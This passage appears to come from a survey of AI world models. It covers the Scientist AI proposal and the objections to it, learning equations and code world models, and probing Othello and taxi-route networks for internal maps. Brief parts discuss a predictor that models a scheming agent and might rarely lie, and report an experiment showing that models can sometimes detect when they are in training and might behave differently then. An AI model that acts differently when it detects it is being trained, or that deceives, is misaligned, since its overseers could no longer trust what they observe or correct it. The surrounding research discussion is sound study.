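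Bengio and colleagues treat the idea that the Predictor's statements carry their ordinary meaning as an assumption to test. They suggest checking whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, whether it treats contradictory statements as incompatible, and whether "X is true" gets a different answer from "someone said X". These tests are worth doing, but a Predictor could pass the first two while reporting what officials would say, since what officials would say doesn't change with the wording either. A more informative test would use past cases in which officials were wrong. An auditor could train the Predictor on records from before the error came to light and check whether it gave the official claim less credence than officials did.

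### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that training for accuracy can avoid producing an agent. A network might learn to plan because planning helps it predict, and then use that ability to pursue a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor can model a scheming agent without being one. Training gives it no reward for steering events, it keeps no memory between queries, and any lie moves its answers away from the posterior. The last point is weaker if lies are rare, because one false answer in a million queries barely changes the average loss. The design therefore requires extra weight on safety questions. The rest of the argument depends on dangerous patterns being rare, and therefore on C and R.

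Another objection is that most text outside science consists of people making claims, so the Predictor may never learn what "X is true" means in politics or everyday life. The reply is that the Explainer must include the truth of each claim as a latent variable, which gives the Predictor practice with such variables in every subject. But practice does not supply the right answers, and some subjects have few measurements that could correct the Predictor's mistakes. For moral questions, Bengio and colleagues promise only a record of who holds which view, and they do not guarantee that the Predictor will converge on moral truth.

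Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, criticised the 2025 proposal for never defining what its world model should cover, and argued that a model of physics alone would miss most of the harm that AI can do to people and institutions. The newer Scientist AI paper largely answers this criticism, because its statements can be about anything, including beliefs and intentions.

Worden also argues that engineers should build world models from symbolic AI or conventional software, because nobody can have a usable theory of how a large neural network works. Worden compares such a network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests would not show that the table is right for other inputs. The safety theorem partly answers this objection, because it offers a theory of which networks training is likely to produce and doesn't require anyone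 to understand the network itself. But it doesn't provide the kind of confidence Worden wants until someone can estimate C and R.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio responded to critics who say that Scientist AI could arrive too late, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. He said that most existing data and techniques would still be useful, that a Predictor could soon help to monitor other companies' agents, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches. Training a frontier-scale model from scratch would still cost billions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be cheaper, but the safety paper specifies that the Predictor does not start from one. A fine-tuned version could provide useful evidence about the method, but the full safety argument would not apply to it.

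Wiblin also noted that people want agents. Bengio said that a Predictor can be turned into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely, and that similar mathematics could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The paper published that summer leaves the safety of these agents to future work.

### Progress so far

LawZero has not published a trained Predictor. The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't test the Scientist AI design. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activations while the models processed a particular sentence, and the models could often identify which sentence it was. This matters for safety because a model that can detect when it is in training might behave differently then.

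LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million in additional funding. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is a guardrail that would estimate whether an action by a system such as Claude or Gemini could cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

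## Can a world model be learned as a readable program?

Scientist AI's explanations would be statements, but the numbers behind them would still come from an unreadable network. Other researchers try to learn the transition model itself in a readable form, such as an equation or a short program. This already works for small systems whose variables are chosen in advance. It works less well when the learner has to find the variables in a picture, handle randomness, or discover a rule that it hasn't been given.

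### Finding an equation

Suppose we record the angle of a swinging pendulum 100 times a second. Let θ be the angle from straight down, in radians, and ω the rate at which it changes. For a one-metre pendulum with some friction, the law might be

dω/dt = −9.8 sin θ − 0.2ω.

*SINDy*, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, looks for such laws in a library of terms that the user writes down beforehand. Here the library might be 1, θ, θ³, sin θ, ω and ω². SINDy assumes that dω/dt is a weighted sum of these terms and that most of the weights are zero. It estimates dω/dt from the recording and finds the weights by least squares. Then it deletes every term whose weight is below a threshold, fits the remaining terms again, and repeats until no more terms drop out. The first fit might be

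dω/dt = −0.02 + 0.06θ + 0.01θ³ − 9.85 sin θ − 0.21ω + 0.03ω².

With a threshold of 0.1, only sin θ and ω survive, and the second fit gives weights close to −9.8 and −0.2.

The result depends on the threshold and the library the user chooses. If the friction weight were 0.05, the same threshold would delete it, and the learned pendulum would swing forever. Leaving sin θ out of the library is worse. SINDy would then fit something like −9.8θ + 1.63θ³, which is almost the same for small swings, so a recording of small swings would not reveal the error. At 0.5 radians, ignoring friction, both formulas give an acceleration of −4.70. At 3 radians, when the pendulum is nearly upright, the true law gives −1.4 and the pendulum falls back, but the substitute gives +14.6, which would push it over the top.

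Noise is a problem too. If each angle is off by about 0.001 radians (a twentieth of a degree), calculating the acceleration from three successive readings gives a typical error of about 25. That is more than twice the largest effect of gravity, so the user has to smooth the data first.

*PySR*, which Miles Cranmer described in 2023, needs only building blocks such as +, × and sin. It randomly changes populations of formulas, for example by swapping a + for a × or inserting part of one formula into another. It fits the constants numerically and keeps the formulas that fit the data well for their length. It then returns a list with the best formula of each length. For the pendulum, the list might start with a multiple of θ, then −9.8 sin θ, then the full law with friction. A person or a scoring rule determines when extra length no longer adds much accuracy.

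A formula can be readable and still describe the wrong mechanism, as the θ³ version does. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiscoverPhysics* that symbolic regression, the general name for such searches, often fits data with complicated formulas that barely resemble the process that produced the data. Rules like "mining stone requires a pickaxe" are also awkward to write as equations but easy to write as code.

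### Letting a language model write the program

A *code world model* is a world model written as an executable program, usually by a language model. Here is one for the tank from the first section, with its sticking valve:

```python
def step(level, valve, command):
    if random() < 0.9:      # the valve obeys nine times in ten
        valve = command
    level = level - 10 + (20 if valve == "open" else 0)
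    return level, valve
```

Most systems produce such programs in a loop. A language model reads a description of the state and some recorded transitions, and drafts a program. Ordinary software runs the draft on the records, compares its predictions with what happened, and sends the mismatches back to the language model, which revises the draft. If the first draft leaves out the sticking, the software might report that at 80 litres, with the valve open and the command "close", the draft predicted 70 litres and a closed valve, but the recorded result was 90 litres and an open one. The language model could then revise the program so that the valve can stick. It could also add a special case for that one record, which would remove the error without improving the program's other predictions. Testing each revision on records that the language model has not seen helps catch such special cases.

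Chance makes the comparison harder. When the command differs from the valve's current position, a draft in which the valve always moves as commanded will disagree with about 10% of the records, because the real valve sticks that often. The correct program draws its own random numbers, so it will disagree with about 18%. In 9% of the records it sticks when the real valve moved, and in another 9% it moves when the real valve stuck. Counting mismatches would therefore favour the wrong program. The learner should instead compare the probability each program assigns to the records. The draft assigns zero probability to sticking, so a single record of the valve sticking rules it out.

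When people already know the rules, a program has a clear advantage over step-by-step prediction by a network. A predictor that gets 95% of steps right has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs from the declared rules of three small simulated worlds. The programs were exact in all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each state directly made at least one error in every run. But the paper's acceptance check tests only whether a program runs and respects the declared constraints. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the check, but none was right in every branch.

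### One program or many small rules?

WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024) keeps a single program and uses a language model to debug it whenever it contradicts the data. Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took a similar approach to games. Their program supplies the legal moves, the next position and the score, and a conventional planner uses it to search for good moves.

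In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated this with well-known games. GPT-5.4 mini's first draft of a program for Connect Four passed its test, and a planner using the program won 29 of 30 games against the same language model choosing moves directly. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a program in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no mistake that could affect a planner. Few games are small enough to check this completely. The language model had also almost certainly memorised the rules, so these results are weak evidence of learning.

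PoE-World, by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), combines many short programs, each with a weight, and was the first method of this kind to reach Atari games. OneLife, from Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, narrows each program to a *law* with two parts. A precondition states when the law applies, and an effect gives probabilities for the few things it changes. If several laws bear on the same quantity, the model combines them as

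p(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^w₁ × φ₂(v)^w₂ × … ,

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose one law has a skeleton stay put with probability 0.9 and step left or right with probability 0.05 each. Another makes all three equally likely. If both weights are 1, the skeleton stays put 90% of the time. If the first law's weight falls to 0.5, it stays put 68% of the time, and if the weight falls to 0, a third of the time. Training adjusts the weights to fit the recorded behaviour, and pushes the weights of bad laws towards zero.

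Khan and colleagues tested OneLife on a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model explored the game for a single episode, with instructions to find out how it worked but no list of rules. The researchers then tested the learned model on sets of 7 to 11 candidate next states, each containing the true state and several impossible ones. OneLife gave the true state the highest probability 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for guessing and 10.8% for PoE-World's way of setting weights. WorldCoder, which assumes that nothing happens by chance, scored zero.

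OneLife outperformed the other methods but still usually ranked an impossible state above the real one. It was better at comparing plans. In all three scenarios, it chose the better of two plans, such as making a sword before fighting rather than fighting at once. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

OneLife's published laws are readable, but they can easily be incomplete. Its law for making a stone pickaxe requires one piece of wood and one of stone, but omits Crafter's requirement that the player be near a crafting table. Anyone who knows the game can find this omission by reading five lines of code, but couldn't find it by reading a neural network's weights. Reading the laws one at a time isn't enough, though, because they can conflict. In one law, skeletons never move, and in another they wander at random. The model's prediction depends on how much weight each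 law has.

The way laws combine can also hide an assumption. OneLife treats the different parts of the next state as independent, given the current state and the action. In the tank, the level rises exactly when the valve sticks open. A model that predicts the two separately would give a 9% probability to the level rising with the valve closed, which is impossible. It would also put the risk of overflow from 80 litres at about one in 100,000, when the true figure is one in 1,000. Checking each law on its own would not reveal the mistake, because both laws are correct. Using one law to predict the level and the valve together fixes it.

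*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single program and applies it to text environments where part of the state is hidden. For example, opening a drawer may reveal an apple that no earlier message mentioned. The program maintains a *belief*, a record of what is probably true. One function updates the belief after an action, another writes the expected message, and a third corrects the belief when the real message arrives. The language model starts from up to 60 recorded transitions, chosen so that each kind of action appears with both successes and failures. In each round of repairs, the system shows the model up to 16 mistakes and accepts a revision only if it reduces errors on separate validation recordings.

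Across seven environments, including household tasks, shopping and Wordle, an agent that used PatchWorld to look one step ahead succeeded in 76.4% of episodes, compared with 74.4% for the same agent with no world model. WorldCoder lowered the average to 64.4% and PoE-World to 69.3%. PatchWorld's whole gain comes from the maze environment. Without it, the averages would be 72.4% with PatchWorld and 72.9% with no model. PatchWorld's clearest benefit is that its finished program uses no language-model tokens for prediction. Looking ahead with a language model did about as well (75.7%) but used roughly 64,000 prediction tokens per task.

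Adding a table of remembered messages to PatchWorld made its predicted wording more accurate but lowered success to 72.9%. (A later section looks at other programs that pass their accuracy tests and still lose.)

### Starting from pictures

The programs discussed so far take structured facts as input. To learn a program from video, a system first has to identify objects from the pixels.

*Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) uses a neural network to find recurring images, called sprites, and place them on an 8-by-8 grid. It then searches for a short program for each sprite, adding or removing if-then rules to reduce the program's errors in predicting the next few frames. The rules use a small purpose-built language, with conditions such as "next to Pac-Man" and actions such as "move towards" and "turn into".

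The researchers recorded a simplified Pac-Man with a single ghost and extracted four frames a second. By their count, two of the four learned programs were correct. In one, the red ghost chases Pac-Man and turns blue when Pac-Man eats a power pellet. In the other, a power pellet disappears when Pac-Man reaches it. The programs for the blue ghost and for the eyes it leaves behind were wrong, because those sprites move partly at random and the language the programs are written in cannot express randomness. Those sprites also appeared less often in the video. The network could not detect the ordinary pellets because they were too small. In River Raid, a shooting game, fuel tanks covered two grid squares in some frames and three in others, so the system never learned how they move.

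Even the "correct" program for the red ghost contains an odd rule that turns the ghost into Pac-Man when it is next to a blue ghost. This should never happen in a game with one ghost. A developer who added a second ghost would want to delete the rule first, which is easy because it is a single line.

VisualPatchWorld divides the work differently. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, noticed that language models often write programs with the wrong kind of law, which no adjustment of the numbers can fix. One of their tasks is Reacher, a robot arm with two links. The horizontal position of its fingertip is

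x = b + l₁ cos α + l₂ cos(α + β),

where b is the position of the base, l₁ and l₂ are the lengths of the links, and α and β are the angles of the joints. Bai and Xiong ran six earlier methods with three language models, and none of the 17 programs that loaded used a trigonometric function. Instead, they all moved the fingertip about directly, as if it weren't attached to an arm.

VisualPatchWorld prompts the language model for six programs at once and requires them to differ in structure, not just in their constants. A standard optimiser then fits each program's constants to the recordings, and the system keeps the program with the smallest error over five steps of new data. In one run, the language model Qwen3.5 proposed the correct formula with both link lengths set to 1 metre, and fitting brought them to within 3% of the true 0.12 metres.

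This only works if the right structure is among the six. A different model, Qwen3-Coder, never proposed the formula, and its success rate on Reacher was 16.4%, the same as for a program in which nothing ever moves. Bai and Xiong then had it write a reference list of 24 standard mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before giving it the task. With this list in the prompt, it proposed the formula and its success rate rose to 84.4%.

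Pushing a T-shaped block was harder, and programs from a single request succeeded only 12.8% of the time. The researchers then analyzed the recordings to determine the block's shape and had the language model write a routine for collisions. The routine had to pass tests of basic physics, such as a check that solid objects do not overlap. A routine that passed seven tests gave 53.1% success but still had two bugs. Adding a test for each bug led to a routine that gave 83.1%, and a better model of the pusher raised success to 92.3%. Although no person wrote the physics code, the tests contain a good deal of physics.

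A program can also fit recorded data well while missing an essential rule. Two Reacher programs had nearly identical constants, but only one stopped the elbow from bending too far. The arm seldom reached that limit in the recordings, so the programs' prediction errors were almost the same. Removing the limit from the better program lowered its success to 82.8%, because the plans then included angles that the arm could not reach.

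The table compares WorldCoder, PoE-World and the method of Lehrach and colleagues with newer systems. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Simple baseline | WorldCoder | PoE-World | Lehrach and colleagues | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, one episode: true next state ranked first (Khan and colleagues) | 8.5 (guessing) | 0.0 | 10.8 | not tested | 18.7 (OneLife) |
| Seven text environments: episodes completed (Bai and colleagues) | 74.4 (no world model) | 64.4 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 76.4 (PatchWorld) |
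| Four control tasks, 892 to 4,320 training transitions each: goals reached (Bai and Xiong) | 22.7 (nothing moves) | 53.0 | 30.1 | 55.3 | 65.0, or 91.2 after revision (VisualPatchWorld) |

The newer system's developers ran each comparison and often had to adapt the older methods to tasks they were not built for. In the control tasks, the older methods also received fewer recordings. The table is therefore better evidence that the newer systems work than that the older methods don't.

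When VisualPatchWorld used only camera images, both to learn and to plan, it averaged 87.6% success on the four control tasks. The neural model LeWM averaged 85.8%, so a readable program can match a network here. The program was well behind LeWM at pushing the block, with 75.6% against 96%. Its success also depended on the software that located the objects. With a cruder version of that software and the same program, success on Reacher fell from 100% to 54.8%.

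### Do language models infer laws or copy them?

A language model that writes a correct program may have worked out the rules from data, recognised a textbook mechanism, or translated rules it was given. The difference matters when nobody has fully described the world being modelled.

Aguilar Martín tested this with a small chess-like game that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to have seen in training, and added a rule that if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the player with more pieces wins. When the written instructions included this rule, GPT-5.4 mini coded it correctly on its first attempt. When the instructions omitted it, neither GPT-5.4 mini nor GPT-5.4 ever recovered it from examples. In one trial, the examples included 54 real transitions that showed the rule at work, but after 12 rounds of correction, both models' programs still lacked it and matched only 95.9% of the examples.

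Some failures of this kind are unavoidable, because no learner can infer a rule from data in which it never appears. The rule decides about 2.5% of random games, so a sample of 40 games has a 36% chance of containing no example of it. With 200 games, the chance falls to 0.6%, yet all 20 runs with each model still missed the rule. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translated rules rather than inferring them, but calls the extension to all language models a conjecture. Another possible explanation is that the models gave the written rules more weight than examples that seemed to contradict them, since a game that reaches the limit is normally a draw.

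*DiscoverPhysics* provides contrary evidence. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, such as a force that periodically reverses direction or invisible particles that pull on visible ones. The agent is told that the laws may be unfamiliar. It places test particles, observes how they move, and can fit the constants of its current theory. A standard run allows 16 rounds of experiments, according to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026). The agent then submits a Python program and a short explanation. It passes if the program's prediction error is below a set limit and another language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by experts.

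Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% within five. Nobody told the agents the laws, so copying can't explain these results. Later models do better, and *A bittersweet lesson in the learning* (amorehead, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was clearly ahead on the benchmark's leaderboard by July 2026.

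The two findings conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.4, the model that missed the chess rule, also did badly in *DiscoverPhysics*, where it passed one world in 22 within five attempts. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing older models with newer ones. The tasks may also matter, since the physics agents chose their own experiments and expected surprises, while the chess programs were written from fixed records and a rulebook that looked complete. Repeating the chess test with current models, and warning them that a rule might be missing, would show which difference matters more.

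Current models still struggle to find a law when nobody tells them to look for one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 language models in a simulated room with balls, boxes and materials for building instruments. In each of 14 versions of the room, one physical law was different. In one version, two balls rose into the air when they were close together. The models explored freely, with no task and no hint that anything was odd. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law, with adequate evidence, in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did.

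Telling GPT-6 Astra that laws might have changed, and giving it a clue about each room, raised its score only to 28.6%, so noticing the anomaly was just part of the difficulty. Its reports almost always had good experimental support, but they often left out part of the law. In one room, it found that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance or whether other red balls would behave the same way. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, but never with enough evidence to pass. In a room with ordinary physics, 36.1% of all the models' reports contained false discoveries or unsupported explanations.

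Anyone who wants to rely on a learned program is safest writing down every rule that people know and using data to test the program, with experiments designed to find what the rules might have missed.

### Where programs fall short

In *DiscoverPhysics*, even the stronger physics agents consistently failed in worlds whose hidden structure included invisible matter, extra dimensions or three kinds of particle. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of any model but gave worse explanations than Claude Opus 4.7. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then adjusted the constants. A program produced this way can be readable and predict well but still mislead anyone who reads it for an explanation.

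Measurement noise makes structure harder to find, though good experiments can compensate. In a world with two particles, explanations failed once noise exceeded 20% of the variation in the data. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect, and its explanations stayed good even at 50%. *NewtonBench* (2025), which has 324 tasks based on altered versions of known laws, found that language models had a clear but fragile ability to discover the altered laws. Wiemann and colleagues report that a very small amount of noise halved success on those tasks.

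Human behavior is harder to describe in code than the motion of particles. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts text-based world models by the kind of world they cover and the form they take. For social worlds, such as conversations and changing preferences, it includes models in ordinary language and in structured records, but none in executable code. This is unsurprising, since code works best when an action has a definite result, whereas the same remark may please one person and offend another. A program could still list the things a person might do, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

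Length may be the hardest limit to overcome. The state in OneLife's version of Crafter has more than 100 entries, and the system requests a new law for every change it observes, so longer episodes produce more laws. Each law may be only a few lines long, but some mistakes appear only when two laws interact, and 200 laws form 19,900 pairs. A well-chosen language can make a program much shorter. On the Pac-Man video, an older method, Game Engine Learning, needed an average of 73 conditions, while Finite Automata Extraction needed fewer than two and predicted new frames almost as accurately. But that game had one ghost on an 8-by-8 grid, and a useful model of a factory or a hospital would be far longer. Whether people can reliably review programs of that size is a separate question.

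## Can people read the world model inside a trained network?

People can partly read small networks that model something people already understand. Researchers have recovered game boards and a street map from networks trained only on lists of moves, and have shown that the networks use them. But a network can contain a good map and still track its position on that map incorrectly, and most of these methods work only if someone already has the true map. Networks that contain information people lack are harder to read, because a program trained to translate their internal numbers may learn to report what people would believe.

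### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games, each written as a list of squares such as E3 or D6. The model was trained only to predict the next move and was not given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. For a version trained without games that opened with C5, the rate was 0.02% on games it could not have memorised.

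Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. Li and colleagues tested whether these contained the state of the board by training *probes*, small classifiers that use the activations to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at best, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

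A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. A tank controller that always sends "close" still takes in the gauge reading, so a probe on its first layer could recover the reading perfectly even though the reading has no effect on the command. A powerful probe might also compute the information itself. In a board game, the moves determine the position, so a large enough probe could work out the position from activations that store only the moves. Comparing probe results on trained and untrained networks helps with this second problem, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

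Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations partway through a game until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its calculation. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Edits worked even for boards that cannot arise in a legal game, so the network was not just looking up familiar positions.

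*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the same network can be described more simply, as recording whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, up from 75% with black and white labels. Adding a fixed vector to the activations changed the network's record of who owned a disc, leaving an average of only 0.10 errors. An auditor's probe may therefore fail because it was trained to find the wrong variable, even if the network contains a closely related one.

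Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it probably uses both the board and the shortcut.

Later work found similar board representations in other networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that even a network with one layer encodes the board linearly, and that editing this information at certain layers changed their networks' next move. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. The models learned similar board features, which the researchers could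 match to the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that a board does not include the mechanism that generates the moves. A board is a state, and a world model also needs a transition model, which for Othello would specify which discs change colour after each move. Nanda and colleagues had found part of such a model in the network's activations, which also mark the discs that have just changed colour. Editing those marks alters the predicted moves.

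### Good directions and an impossible map

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network knows the state. In one example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for tests that go beyond the next move.

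Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. A computer generated routes through a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some networks trained on shortest routes, others on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and others on random walks. The networks then gave directions for new journeys. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible, and 97% of those from the shortest-route network were the shortest.

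Vafa and colleagues added two tests. Two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination, should allow the same onward journeys. The *compression* score is the share of such pairs for which the network allows the same onward journeys. Some onward journeys are possible from one place but not from another, and the *distinction* score is the share of these that the network correctly tells apart. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. All scores in the table are percentages.

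| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the taxi | Compression | Distinction | Possible routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Random walks | about 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the shortest-route network's success from 99% to 66%. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so roughly two-thirds of journeys would have had no detour. Almost any detour therefore seems to have made it fail. The random-walk network handled detours much better, completing 51% of journeys even when 75% of turns were detours.

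The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's journeys. Their drawing program used real streets wherever it could, but it had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so a few wrong turns alone don't explain the impossible streets.

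### A good map, badly used

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. The activations also encoded most of the streets. Given an intersection and a legal turn, a linear probe identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time, even for starting points left out of its training.

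To test whether the network used this map, the researchers edited the taxi's encoded position when it was one move from its destination. The new position was a different corner, also one move from the destination but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new corner. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases after edits that used random intersections.

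The failures came mostly from errors in the network's record of the taxi's position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns, which is called superposition. If the pattern for the true intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network may then output a turn that is legal there but not at the true intersection. This happened most on long journeys, while the taxi was still far from its destination. Training journeys started 9 moves from the destination, while those used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away.

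When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but the detour gain closes only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, and the compression gain about a third, so other problems remain.

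The study still found poor maps in the shortest-route networks. In the smaller network, only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard, although Vafa and colleagues' probe had located its taxi in 91% of examples. An average over all journeys can be high even when results are poor at many intersections. The shortest-route networks did contain a working "compass", a representation of the direction to the destination, which helps explain how they could give good directions with a poor map.

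An audit must therefore test both whether the map inside a network is accurate and whether the network can locate the current position on it under unfamiliar conditions. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the patterns for intersections only because they already knew where the taxi was.

### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained their orbits and applied to new problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that makes Kepler's kind of prediction has learned anything like Newton's laws. The network, trained on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1).

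They then gave the network a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities should learn this quickly. It did badly, even after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Next, the researchers trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used PySR to find a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. PySR found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When a model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR found the correct law every time.

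The comparison puts the network at a slight disadvantage. A planet's mass hardly affects its path, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Orbits therefore provide little evidence about the strength of the force, while the comparison model received the masses directly. This might explain some of the errors, but not why most of the formulas leave out distance, which was available to the network.

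In the same study, the researchers also tested networks on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. The transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 with or without prior training on Othello. The networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal moves. One network often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got all the legal moves right.

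This result is compatible with the successful probes because the two methods measure different things. A probe finds information that the activations contain, while the labelling test shows which information a network relies on when it learns something new. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the taxi network groups intersections with the same legal turns, alongside its detailed map. The grouping helps because a network that confuses two intersections in the same group will still choose a legal turn. The groups are a reason to doubt that a network will use its map on a new task without further training, but they are not evidence that the map is missing.

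### Asking an agent to choose

If a network makes decisions, an auditor can also learn about its world model by changing the problem and noting when its decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet without seeing it, and scores 1 for a correct bet. We tell it that, with probability q, someone has covered the lawn and kept it dry, and that otherwise someone has turned on the sprinkler. If the sprinkler wets the grass with probability p, the agent should bet on "wet" when (1 − q)p is more than 0.5. If it switches to "dry" at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. This is the probability of wet grass under do(sprinkler on), so the auditor has learned about a causal effect from the agent's bets.

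Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent makes the best decision after every intervention in a broad class, its decisions are enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects its score. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. In the lawn example, a shortfall of up to 0.05 means p could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

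The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must know which intervention took place and cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including random mixtures of them. Its decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers forecasting the weather but not opening a valve. The auditor must know how the score works, and the best decision must depend on the environment. The proof also excludes a few finely balanced environments, and the paper's simulations had only two hidden variables. The theorem also implies that if the training data are not enough to identify the causal model, no learner can acquire this degree of adaptability from them.

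The theorem by Richens and colleagues from the first section does cover actions that change the environment. It assumes an agent that pursues many multi-step goals under fixed rules, sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. The environment must have at least two actions and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The theorem's error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the longest chain of goals the agent can handle, so halving the bound requires chains about four times as long.

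The multi-step goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For example, "close" may be the best way to lower the water whether the valve responds 60% or 90% of the time, so choosing it doesn't reveal which probability is correct. However, an agent needs to be good at only n suitable goals, not every goal of that length.

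Two papers from 2026 relax other conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers agents that see only part of the state or choose actions partly at random. An agent that chooses partly at random must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, and the error bound is weaker. For a valve that responds to commands 90% of the time and goals 101 steps long, the bound roughly doubles, from 0.042 to 0.08.

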